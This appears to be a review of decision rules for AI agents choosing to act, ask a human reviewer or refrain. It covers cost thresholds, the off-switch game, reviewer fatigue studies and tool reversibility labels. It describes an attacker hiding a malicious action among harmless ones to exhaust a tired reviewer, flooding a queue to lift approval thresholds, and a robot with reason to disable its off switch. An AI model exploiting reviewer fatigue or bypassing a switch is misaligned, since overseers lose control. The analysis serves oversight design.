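There is no point in asking the reviewer about this payment, because even approval would not justify making it. Of 100,000 payments with a 1% chance of being wrong, 1,000 are wrong and 99,000 are right. The reviewer approves 200 of the wrong ones and 97,020 of the right ones, so about 0.2% of the approved payments are wrong. But a payment that gains $100 if right and loses $500,000 if wrong is worth making only if the chance of error is below 0.02%, so the risk after approval is still about ten times too high.

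If the reviewer missed 1% of mistakes instead of 20%, the upper threshold would rise from 0.09% to 1.8%, and the agent should ask. If the reviewer never missed a mistake, the agent should ask at any risk up to 95%, however large the loss.

Requiring approval from several reviewers could also help. If three people each miss 20% of wrong payments and make their mistakes independently, all three will approve only 0.8% of wrong payments. Asking them is worth about 38 dollars, even with three times the cost of asking and more false rejections. But three people who read the same misleading summary may all make the same mistake, and then the second and third approvals add very little.

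An agent that refrains from making the payment can leave it to a person who enters the details from the original invoice, or it can suggest a smaller payment first. It shouldn't treat a quick approval as enough protection however large the possible loss, especially since the miss rate may rise when a reviewer has many requests.

### Checking before acting

An agent can sometimes check a fact itself instead of asking a person. The same formulas apply, with c as the cost of the check and m and f as its error rates.

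Wang and colleagues study agents that rely on stored memories. In their example, an agent saved a shipping address sixty days ago. It can reasonably send routine documents there without checking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. If it can't, it should decline to send the item.

If the chance of error stays the same and the loss from an error grows, the best choice provably changes from proceeding to checking, and then to declining without a check. If checks are too expensive, checking is never the best choice. A check that is always right remains worthwhile however large the loss, as long as it costs less than the gain from acting multiplied by the chance that the action is safe. With a 100-dollar gain and a 1% risk of error, that limit is 99 dollars.

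The researchers built a gate on this principle, called AMV-Guard, and tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents use tools for messaging and phone settings. They let an agent store facts, secretly changed some of them, and recorded the first action it then proposed. An agent that always proceeded did harm in 67% of the cases the gate could assess. Running every available check reduced this to 24%, at an average cost of 1.98 units. AMV-Guard reduced it to zero at an average cost of 1.22 units, but carried out an approved action in only 44% of cases, compared with 63% when the agent ran every check.

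In tests that varied only the size of the loss, AMV-Guard ran checks in 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. A version that ignored the loss took harmful actions in 64.2% of the high-loss cases, while AMV-Guard took none.

A gate that evaluates checks one at a time can skip checks that are useful only in combination. Suppose an agent is unsure of both a recipient's name and the account number. Confirming just one still leaves too much risk to act, so the gate may run neither check. In one ToolSandbox configuration, having the gate look two checks ahead raised the share of safe actions it allowed from 17% to 100%.

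The results were weaker in a second environment, AppWorld, where the researchers used a simplified version of the gate. Harmful actions fell from 19% to 7.9% of the cases assessed, but task completion also fell, from 35.5% to 28%. Even in ToolSandbox, 7% of all runs ended in harm once the researchers counted mistakes in the agent's planning, which a check of stored facts can't catch.

### How many confirmations?

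In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design an AI agent whose goal is to preserve people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have. Such an agent has a reason to ask again before it obeys an order, because asking may catch a mistake and because an irreversible action removes the person's chance to change their mind. Heitzig and Potham calculate how often the agent should ask.

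In their model, a person wants the agent to do either A or B. The person gives an order, and the agent then asks for confirmation a fixed number of times. At each step the person gives the wrong answer with probability ε. If the answers conflict, the process starts again. Each step also reduces the value of reaching the goal to a fraction γ, the discount factor. The agent chooses k, the number of steps including the order itself, to make this as large as possible:

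γ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k)).

The numerator is the discounted chance that the person gets every step right in one round. The denominator accounts for rounds that end in conflicting answers. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error rate of 0.1, the best k is 2, meaning the order plus one confirmation.

| Steps (k) | Value to the person | Chance that the final action is wrong |
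|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.964 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.14% |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.02% |

A second confirmation would make the final action more reliable, but in this model the improvement isn't worth the extra delay. However, the model counts a wrong action only as a failure to reach the goal and ignores any further damage. If that damage exceeds about half the value of the goal, a second confirmation is worth the delay, based on the table's figures. An irreversible deletion or payment made in error could easily do that much damage.

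The best number of confirmation steps doesn't always rise with the person's error rate. At a discount factor of 0.99, the best number is one if the person errs 1% of the time, three at 30%, and back down to two at 48%. Someone who is wrong almost half the time often fails to confirm a correct order, so more questions mainly cause more restarts.

The calculation also assumes that each answer is independent of the others. But a person who has misunderstood the situation, or who clicks "yes" out of habit, will confirm the same mistake every time. A second question is more useful if it gives the person new information, such as how many records a deletion will remove.

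### When the estimate of p is wrong

The agent needs an estimate of p, and a language model's stated confidence is a poor one. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the error rate predicted from raw confidence differed from the actual rate by an average of 32 percentage points. The gap was still 8 points after they adjusted the estimates using past data.

An error of that size matters little if the threshold is 17%, but it far exceeds a threshold of 0.17%. The ToolSandbox results also can't show how well the gate handles rare mistakes, because two thirds of the actions in that test were harmful when nobody checked them.

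Suppose an agent estimates a 0.1% risk for a production change when the real risk is 1%. It acts because its estimate is below the threshold, and gives up about 33 dollars compared with asking. For a final payment, the lower threshold is about one error in 57,000. An agent would need about 170,000 payments in a row without an error to show with 95% confidence that its error rate was that low. Few companies have such a record, and a new model or kind of payment would make it less relevant.

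*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule also fails to give the best balance of errors and rejections if the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class of pattern, which gave better results on satellite and aerial images. An agent could similarly have separate thresholds for deletions, system changes and payments, based on how often it had been wrong about each.

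Another response is to use only the ranking of the estimates. *LEASH* (2026) describes a system in which a weaker agent hands difficult computer tasks to a stronger one. Its designers choose what share of tasks to hand over, then set the uncertainty threshold so that roughly that share exceeds it. This works even if the uncertainty scores aren't real probabilities, and it keeps the workload predictable. But designers can't determine how many questions are worth asking from a ranking by uncertainty alone, because the most uncertain 5% of tasks may all be harmless, or the next 5% may include a disastrous payment.

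### When the loss is unknown, repeated or someone else's

If L is uncertain, the agent should use its average value, provided that the size of the loss is unrelated to the chance of a mistake or the chance that the reviewer misses it. If a production change that goes wrong has a 90% chance of costing 5,000 dollars and a 10% chance of costing 500,000, the average loss is 54,500 dollars. The threshold for asking is then 0.016%, about a tenth of the threshold for a 5,000-dollar loss. Nearly all of the average comes from the unlikely case, which is harder to estimate.

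The formula stops being useful if L has no upper limit. As L grows, both thresholds fall towards zero, so any reviewer who ever misses a mistake becomes useless and the agent should refrain from any action with the slightest risk. If refraining also carries an unlimited risk, the calculation gives no answer.

The rule also treats each action separately, although agents often repeat a mistake. Suppose an agent will make 1,000 production changes based on one reading of an instruction, and there is a 0.1% chance that the reading is wrong. For each change alone, the risk is below the 0.17% threshold, so the agent should act. But if the reading is wrong, all 1,000 changes are wrong and the loss is $5 million. Since one question covers the whole batch, the threshold for asking falls to 0.05%, and the agent should ask.

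*The Controllability Trap* (2026), a paper on safeguards for military AI agents, proposes limiting the total irreversibility of an agent's actions. Each tool call gets an irreversibility score between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the scores. When the total reaches a limit set by a commander, the agent must stop and ask for renewed authorisation. It must also show its planned tool calls and how much of the limit they would use. With a limit of 10, an agent making deletions that score 0.2 each would stop after 50. This method doesn't require an estimate of p, but it treats 50 routine deletions the same as 50 reckless ones.

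The losses may also fall on people who have no say in the decision. Horvitz recommends acting when the expected value for the user is higher than that of inaction, which leaves out harm to anyone else. Suppose a faulty production change costs a company 5,000 dollars and its customers another 45,000. At a 1% risk, the agent should ask a reviewer if the company counts only its own loss, but refrain if it counts everyone's. Wang and colleagues recommend documenting and auditing any handwritten loss function, because a wrong value can move the boundary between acting and declining without anyone noticing.

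If an agent adds up everyone's gains and losses, a large benefit to one person can still outweigh serious harm to another. Heitzig and Potham limit this by requiring that gains to one person can't make up for certain losses to another who started with equal power. They measure power in bits, where one bit is the ability to choose between two outcomes. In one version of their formula, no gains to seven other people who started with the same choice could justify taking away a person's last choice between two outcomes, but large enough gains to eight could.

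### Hard prohibitions or calculated thresholds?

A hard prohibition forbids an action whatever its estimated risk and benefit. *Think Before You Act* (2026), which bases rules for agents on a model of human self-control, includes such prohibitions. It requires an agent to stop and pass the decision to a person if a rule forbids the action outright, if the action is irreversible, or if it isn't clear whether the action is allowed. Irreversible actions need human confirmation even if they appear to comply with every rule.

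The case for prohibitions is strongest where nobody can measure the inputs to a calculation. The system that estimates p is often the same one that may have misread the request, and an attacker may be able to mislead it about both p and the request. Roitman (2026) warns in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that a malicious web page can contain instructions that an agent then follows. If software outside the model blocks a command, the agent can't run it even if it concludes that it should. Reviewers can also easily check a log to see whether the agent ran a forbidden command, but they can't tell from the log whether its estimate of a 0.001% risk was correct.

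However, a prohibition gives up the gains from every safe action it blocks. Wang and colleagues point out that users bear this loss when their legitimate requests go unmet. Banning an action however low its risk also amounts to treating the possible loss as unlimited, which few people would accept when the action is a small payment.

The disagreement is partly about how far to trust the estimates, and the rule can be used to calculate how much trust is enough. Suppose the agent estimates a 0.05% risk for the 500,000-dollar payment. If the estimate is right, asking a reviewer gains about 43 dollars on average. If the real risk is ten times higher, asking loses about 407 dollars on average, because the reviewer misses too many mistakes. A company that sees more than about a 10% chance of such an underestimate would do better to forbid the payment. The same calculation would rarely justify forbidding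 the 50-dollar deletion, because refraining would not be the best choice even if the estimate were ten times too low.

A company can justify prohibiting an agent's action on expected cost alone when the possible loss is large and there is no reliable record of the agent's errors. If the action is frequent and the losses are modest, the company can measure the error rate and has little reason to give up the gains from letting the agent act.

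AMV-Guard combines the two approaches. It allows an action only if the action's expected loss and probability of serious harm are both below fixed limits, then uses expected costs to determine whether another check is worthwhile. The limits rely on estimates that may be wrong, so they are weaker than an outright ban on a command.

### Rules that combine several conditions

Many designers use simple conditions instead of calculating expected values. Under Roitman's rule, an agent passes an action to a person if the agent's confidence of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds what it may spend by itself.

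This rule is easy to apply and requires review of irreversible actions even when the agent is highly confident. With the illustrative values, however, it can require an unnecessary review or omit a worthwhile one. An irreversible payment of 15 dollars with a 1% risk would go to a reviewer, although asking is worth about 7 dollars less than acting. The rule might also let the agent make a reversible production change without asking if the agent was 99% confident and the change cost little to make. But if a faulty change would cause a 5,000-dollar outage before anyone reversed it, asking is worth 33 dollars more than acting.

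The second failure comes from comparing confidence with one fixed threshold and counting only what the agent spends. A designer could correct it by lowering the permitted risk as the possible loss rises, and by counting damage that occurs before a repair. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run networks and IT systems, also treats the risk threshold as a setting to calibrate for each deployment rather than a constant that the language model supplies. It recommends that an agent stop if required evidence is missing or observations keep contradicting each other. The agent can then recognise that it knows too little without a precise estimate of p.

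Roitman's rule also has no condition for refraining. Every action that fails a test goes to a person, even the 500,000-dollar payment that the reviewer in the example can't make safe enough. To use the rule for such payments, a designer would need to add an upper limit on risk, above which the agent declines the action or leaves a person to carry it out from the original documents.

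## Reviewers who make mistakes, tire or lack information

The rule for acting, asking or refraining uses a fixed miss rate for the reviewer, such as 20%, and a fixed cost per question, such as 5 dollars. In practice, both depend on what the reviewer knows, how many other requests are waiting and how many the reviewer has already answered. In some models of reviewers with these limits, asking more often makes the outcome worse.

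### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a game between a robot and a human that works much like an approval gate. The robot has an action ready but doesn't know the action's value to the human (U in the table). It can act at once, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or presses the off switch. She knows the action's value but can't write it down for the robot in advance. The robot's only goal is to get the best result for her, so both receive the same payoff.

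| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets the robot proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Announce and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human presses the switch only when U is negative, so a robot that waits avoids every loss and keeps every gain. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two moves, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

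In the dataset example, the deletion has a 98% chance of being worth 100 dollars and a 2% chance of losing 3,900 dollars. Acting immediately is worth 20 dollars on average, and waiting for a rational human's decision is worth 98 dollars, so the robot gains 78 dollars by deferring to her. This gain is the quasi-option value from the earlier calculation, because a human who is always right provides the same information as waiting a day did.

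The gain from waiting depends on the human's choice being related to U. If lightning might trip the switch at random, waiting would be worth an average of U and zero, and the robot would do at least as well by choosing the better of the two on its own.

The gain also depends on how uncertain the robot is. Suppose its estimate of U follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 dollars. Deferring to a rational human is then worth about 40 dollars if the average is zero, 8 dollars if it is 100, and less than a dollar if it is 200. If the robot understates its uncertainty and uses a standard deviation of 50 dollars with an average of 100, it calculates a gain of only 42 cents. The original game has no cost of asking, but if asking cost 5 dollars, this robot would act alone even though the correct gain of 8 dollars exceeds the cost.

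Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants leads it to defer readily but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### When the human errs

The researchers show that the case for deferring to a human weakens when the human chooses badly and the robot already has a good idea of what to do. For example, an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

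To calculate the effect, they assume that the human lets an action proceed with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). If β is close to zero, she almost always chooses correctly, and if β is very large, she might as well toss a coin. When the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is how fast the probability of approval rises as the action gets better, and E[π′] is its average. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her choices being related to U, and it counts for more when the robot is uncertain. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

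The dataset example has only two outcomes, so the gain from deferring can be calculated directly. With β at 1,000 dollars, the human approves 52% of the good deletions and 2% of the bad ones. Deferring to her is still worth 30 dollars more than acting. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 10 dollars less than acting.

This kind of human makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake, which is a generous assumption about real reviewers. A reviewer who doesn't know that the accountants need a dataset is no more likely to reject its deletion when the loss would be larger.

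*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removes the assumption. It allows any belief about U and gives the human one probability of being right about good actions and another for bad ones. The value of asking is then the gains from the good actions she approves minus the losses from the bad actions she approves. This matches the earlier formula for asking, except that it leaves out the burden of asking. The robot should act without asking if the gains she would block exceed the losses she would prevent.

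In the dataset deletion example, a reviewer who wrongly rejects 2% of good deletions blocks about 2 dollars of gains on average. If that reviewer catches fewer than 2.5% of the bad deletions, the review does more harm than good, even if asking is free. A single accuracy figure can hide this, because a reviewer who approves every deletion is right 98% of the time but never prevents a loss.

In both analyses, a robot that believes its human is unreliable has a reason to bypass her, even though it is trying to serve her. If an agent estimates the reviewer's miss rate itself, an error in that estimate can lead it to skip the review that would have caught its other errors. This is a reason to enforce the gate in software outside the model and to have someone else measure the reviewer's miss rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in their game the robot can learn about U only from the human's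 decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### When the agent knows something the reviewer doesn't

The human in the off-switch game knows whether the action is good for her. A person reviewing an agent's command often doesn't, because they haven't read the files the agent has. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models a case in which only the human knows what she values and only the agent knows how its action is likely to turn out.

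In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound, which the operator can't see from the floor. To an operator who minds accidents, the grab is worth 430 on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is failing. Another kind of operator would want the grab to go ahead either way. The robot assigns a 50% probability to its operator being the first kind. Asking the operator lowers the payoff by 100.

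A robot that has found a failing bracket should ask for approval when the operator is likely enough to want to stop it. The threshold is the loss from asking divided by the harm that a stop would avoid. Here that is 100/840, or about 12%, and the chance is 50%, so the robot should ask. Any loss from the oversight itself would be subtracted from the harm avoided. How often brackets fail doesn't affect the threshold, because the robot asks only after finding a failing one, and the operator learns of the failure from the request.

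But the operator has to understand the request as a warning. Suppose 30% of brackets are failing and she treats the request as a routine form. Judged by the general odds, the grab is worth 49 on average, so she approves it. A robot that expects this approval gains nothing by asking, so it goes ahead and the shelf comes down. If she had treated each request as a warning, the average value per proposed grab would have been 96.

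An operator who goes by the general odds would intervene only if more than about 34% of brackets were failing. This threshold is also why requests need to be rare. If only 1% of brackets were failing, a request would raise the operator's estimate above 34% only if the robot asked about fewer than roughly 2% of the safe grabs. If an agent asks about every action, its requests don't help the reviewer tell risky actions from safe ones.

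The operator may learn to stop trusting the robot's proposals after seeing enough toppled shelves, but when the actions are irreversible, the damage done in the meantime can't be undone. Alternatively, the robot can ask only when it finds a hazard, so that she learns that a request signals danger and blocks the next action it asks about. Tong's results are mathematical, with no experiments on people or software. Tong recommends designing the interface so that people can trust a request as a warning, or so that requests are rare enough to be informative.

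### Deferral to imperfect reviewers in a river study

In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured how much a deferral system depends on the accuracy of its reviewers. A program uses weather and river data to determine whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon, and on some days it leaves the decision to a reviewer. The reviewers are simulated, and each gives the wrong answer at a fixed rate.

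Without review, the program was 92.7% accurate on 1,208 test days. Passing 44% of the days to reviewers who were 90% accurate reduced overall accuracy to 91.3%. With reviewers who were 95% accurate, overall accuracy was 93.6%, higher than without review.

The program would have been right 93.05% of the time on the days it passed to a reviewer, so a reviewer had to beat that figure to help. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time does about 3 percentage points worse than the program on those days. Because they make up 44% of all days, overall accuracy falls by about 1.3 points.

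The researchers set the penalty for missing a hot day at 100 times the penalty for a review, and the penalty for a false alarm at only 3 times. It can therefore make sense to pass on days that the program usually gets right, even a day that is 98% likely to be safe, and accuracy alone is a poor measure of the result. Even reviewers who were only 70% accurate reduced the average daily penalty from about 2.6 times that of a review to 2.0 times. Telling the system how inaccurate they were reduced it further, to 1.6 times, because it then asked them less often.

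However, a fully automatic version that called a day hot whenever there was a modest chance of heat had a loss of only 0.6. An agent's equivalent is to refrain from acting when in doubt. Such caution worked far better here than consulting a poor reviewer.

The simulated reviewers were equally likely to err on easy and hard days. People probably make more mistakes on hard cases, which are also the cases a system is most likely to send them. The study tested fixed quotas for how many days went to review, but its simulated reviewers were just as accurate under a heavy workload as a light one.

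### One person, many agents

Attention is scarce when one person answers for several agents, but many cost formulas leave this out. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026), for example, adds the same amount for every decision that an agent passes to a person, so the hundredth request counts no more than the first.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that direct their questions to the same person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. It can search old records, ask the person, or work on parts of the task that don't need the answer. The person is only sometimes available and answers at most one question per period.

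An agent with nothing else to do should search the records until a certain number of searches have failed, and then ask a person, because each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they do, and that if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. Each search counts as a loss of 0.1, each period of delay as a loss of 1, and the person's time to answer as a loss of 1. The person is available in half of the periods. The number of failures the agent should accept before asking then depends on the loss from interrupting the person.

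| Cost of the interruption | Failed searches before asking | Chance that one more search would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 21% |
| 8 | 3 | 8% |
| 60 | 6 | 1% |

While an agent waits for a person to answer its question, it should keep looking for the answer itself, as long as the chance of success multiplied by the cost that success would save exceeds the cost of the search. In this example, it should stop after five failures. If it finds the answer before the person replies, it withdraws the question.

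In one of the researchers' examples, letting an agent withdraw a question gives the person more work. An agent that can't withdraw the question searches first, and the person answers half the time. An agent that can withdraw it asks at once, because it can still search after asking. The person then answers 75% of the time, but the total cost falls slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, because the task finishes sooner. An agent with other work to do also has a reason to ask earlier, because it can do that work while it waits. Asking few questions therefore doesn't prove that an agent uses a person's time well.

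Each question also delays the others. If two agents are stuck and only the person can help them, the less urgent one waits longer. The extra loss is that agent's loss per period of delay divided by the probability that the person is available. If the agent loses 1 per period and the person is available half the time, sharing the person adds a loss of 2. The total grows quickly with the number of stuck agents because each pair adds its own loss. Ten equally urgent agents stuck at once form 45 pairs, for a total of 90, and an eleventh adds another 20.

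Because of these delays, no method of scoring each question separately always puts the right one first. In one example, the person should answer urgent task A before task B. But when task C arrives, which only the person can resolve, B should go first, because A's agent will probably find its answer in the records, leaving the person free for C.

Wang, Liu and Wang propose a policy that penalizes each question for the delay it causes, which is estimated from pairs of tasks. In simulations, it cost 2.3% less than a policy that ignored these delays when there were four tasks, and 12.1% less when there were 48. They also tested it on language-model agents that chose suppliers and could ask a scripted human who always gave the right answer. When searches were expensive and the human was available a quarter of the time, the policy saved 11% on average, but with a standard deviation of 27% across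 the ten sets of tasks. When searches were expensive and the human was always available, it made no difference.

In this model, agents ask questions to get missing facts, not permission, and they never act on a guess. But an approval request waits in the same queue and delays whatever is behind it.

### A reviewer who tires

The person in that model answers the last question as accurately as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) assumes instead that a reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, the reviewer's capacity, and then gets worse. Each review beyond that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, until the chance reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have about a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action at the fiftieth review.

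Turan combined this assumption with 125 hand-labelled actions of coding agents, most of them chosen to be difficult. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, a language model scored the ambiguous ones, and actions that scored above a threshold went to the reviewer. The safest threshold was intermediate, because a high one let dangerous actions run without review and a low one exhausted the reviewer before many of the dangerous actions arrived.

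| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from a model. Turan points out that the pattern follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that nobody has fitted the fatigue curve to real reviewers of agent actions. The danger levels are high partly because the actions were hard to classify.

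The result also requires a risk score accurate enough to identify which requests to drop. If dangerous actions were spread evenly and the system chose at random which ones to send, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch about 48% of the dangerous actions when shown all 125 actions, and about 41% when shown only 80. A tired reviewer still catches some dangerous actions in this model, so sending fewer requests helps only if most of the dropped ones are harmless.

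Even the labels are debatable. When Turan had a language model judge the actions in three roles, it called 45 of them safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic role. A reviewer who rejects an action labeled safe may just be less tolerant of risk than the person who wrote the label.

An attacker can exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, a gate that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A gate that sent 26% stopped every attack until there were about 100 harmless actions, but it also failed when there were enough of them.

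### What share of actions to leave unreviewed

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a formula for how much to review. If a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, the average cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + ba).

Here c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and b measures how far errors spread. Harm grows faster than the share of unreviewed actions because one error can cause others. For example, an unreviewed mistake in a supplier's record can lead to several wrong orders later.

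Leaving slightly more unreviewed changes the cost at a rate of −c + h + 2hba. Setting this to zero gives the cheapest share:

a* = (c − h)/(2hb).

If c is at most h, the company should review everything. If c is at least h(1 + 2b), it should review nothing. If c is between these limits, it should review only some actions.

Suppose a review costs 10 dollars and b is 1.5.

| Expected harm per unreviewed action | Best share to leave unreviewed | Cost per action at that share | Cost of reviewing everything | Cost of reviewing nothing |
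|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 78% | $7.28 | $10.00 | $7.50 |
| $8 | 8% | $9.92 | $10.00 | $20.00 |

The optimum shifts a lot with the harm, but a simple policy comes close to it in each row. Reviewing nothing costs only 22 cents more than the optimum in the first case, and reviewing everything costs only 8 cents more in the second. Choosing the wrong simple policy is expensive. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured h or b for agents in real use. They suggest that readers log an agent's actions for a week and estimate the numbers.

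The formula assumes that review removes all harm and that the cost per review is constant. Suppose instead that reviewers tire, so the cost of each review rises with the share of actions reviewed, from 10 dollars when almost none are reviewed to 15 dollars when all are. In the 8-dollar case, the best share to leave unreviewed then rises from 8% to about 35%.

The formula also uses one average harm for all actions, so the company can't use it to decide which ones to review. That decision still requires a separate threshold for each kind of action.

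### How a busy reviewer changes the threshold

In the rule for deciding whether to act, ask or refrain, congestion raises c and fatigue raises m. The effect is clearest for the production change from the earlier example, which gains 100 dollars if right and loses 5,000 if wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that a long queue adds 20 dollars to c by delaying other work, and fatigue raises the miss rate m from 20% to 60%.

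| Reviewer | Cost of asking | Miss rate | Ask if the risk exceeds | Refrain if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, no queue | $5 | 20% | 0.17% | 8.5% |
| Fresh, long queue | $25 | 20% | 0.67% | 6.6% |
| Tired, no queue | $5 | 60% | 0.35% | 3.0% |
| Tired, long queue | $25 | 60% | 1.35% | 2.4% |

The range of risks for which an agent should ask for approval shrinks from both ends when the reviewer is tired and the queue is long. Changes with a 1% or 5% risk should go to a fresh reviewer. If only the tired reviewer is available, the agent does better to make the 1% change without asking and should drop the 5% change.

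A fixed approval threshold doesn't account for reviewers' workload. If a company lowers the threshold to be safe, reviewers get more requests and may answer them more slowly or miss some, including requests that already needed approval under the old threshold. Some companies adjust for workload. Wang, Liu and Wang mention that when staffing is tight, the restaurant booking company OpenTable can change the thresholds at which its AI customer-service agents turn to a person.

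If the approval threshold rises automatically as the queue grows, an attacker could send harmless requests until a risky action no longer needs approval. A company can limit this danger by always requiring approval for actions with large possible losses, which would stay blocked until a reviewer has time for them.

The agent can also wait for a better reviewer. For the change with a 1% risk, acting alone is worth $49, asking the tired reviewer is worth $42, and asking a fresh reviewer with no queue is worth $82. If the reviewer will be rested in the morning, the agent should hold the change overnight as long as the delay costs less than $33.

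## Tests of whether agent actions can be undone

A company that wants its agents to ask before irreversible actions must first know which actions are irreversible. Before language models could use tools, researchers worked on this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a program to do a task and then return to the starting state. If the program estimated that its next step would prevent it from returning, it stopped the attempt.

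*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proposes penalising an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. It scores each situation by γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to reach it and γ is slightly below one, so a situation the agent can never reach again scores zero.

A company can't let an agent repeatedly delete its customer database to learn whether the data can be recovered. Designers of tool-using agents therefore usually specify in advance which actions can be undone.

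### The labels that tools carry

The official blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four yes-or-no labels that developers can attach to their tools.

| Label | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes can destroy something, not only add to it | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call has no further effect | False |
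| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems | True |

None of these labels records whether an action can be undone. In the protocol, destructiveHint distinguishes destructive changes from additive ones, although Roitman describes it as a mark of irreversible actions. Overwriting a file is destructive but easy to reverse if there is a saved copy. Sending an email is additive, but the sender may be unable to take it back.

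The defaults are cautious, but a developer can set any label wrongly, so the protocol requires applications to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) points out that a label protects users only if the application responds to it by asking them for confirmation. The server that provides the tool can request confirmation itself, but only through an application that supports such requests. If the application doesn't, the protocol does not specify whether the server should proceed or refuse.

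*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) counted the labels on 98,291 tools in the protocol's official registry. On 52.8% of them, destructiveHint was meaningless because the tool was also labeled read-only. Without the largest publisher, the share was 26.0%. On servers with several tools, about four fifths of the tools typically had the same combination of labels. The researchers didn't call any of the tools, so they couldn't tell how many labels are wrong.

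*Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) counts five separate proposals for new labels since the protocol introduced the current ones.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose a scale from R0 to R4 and apply it to 536 tools on 20 servers.

| Class | Can the action be undone? | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | There is nothing to undo | Act | 333 |
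| R1, restorable | Yes, exactly | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A later action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Only with a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | No | Never act alone | 115 |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets all three of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration. For example, a log may completely record an agent's edits, but the agent may lack the authority to restore the earlier state, or an outsider may already have seen the change.

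Each tool starts with the class of its broadest effect. A rule can lower the class for a narrower use, such as previewing an edit without saving it, but only if the call matches a form the rule describes. The classifier assigns R4 to any call it doesn't recognise, so a gap in the registry leads to an unnecessary approval request instead of an unnoticed deletion. However, a company with many unlisted tools would send its reviewers a lot of requests about harmless calls.

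About 21% of the tools are in R4, whereas Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. The two figures are compatible because the registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it.

### How well the ratings agree

Waghmare and Sufi translated the protocol's labels into classes to compare them with the registry's. Read-only tools became R0, and tools that change outside systems became R4. Of the rest, destructive tools became R3 and the others R1. The translated class differed from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. It was higher for 85 and lower for 33.

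If an agent asks for approval at R2 and above, 61 of those differences change whether it asks. Following the labels instead of the registry, it would ask about 41 more tools and no longer ask about 20 others. Ten of those 20 are listed as irreversible in the registry but labelled read-only. The labels also can't express R2, because none of them covers compensation.

The registry may also be wrong. Sufi reviewed 150 of its entries with help from an AI system and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings, or 50.7%, matched the registry, while 67 were higher and 6 were lower.

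Most of the disagreement is in the middle of the scale. At the ends, R0 and R4, 58 of 68 ratings matched, but in R1 to R3 only 17 of 80 did. Of the 31 tools the registry put in R1, Sufi left one there and moved the other 30 to higher classes. An agent could use those 30 tools without approval under the registry's classes, but not under Sufi's.

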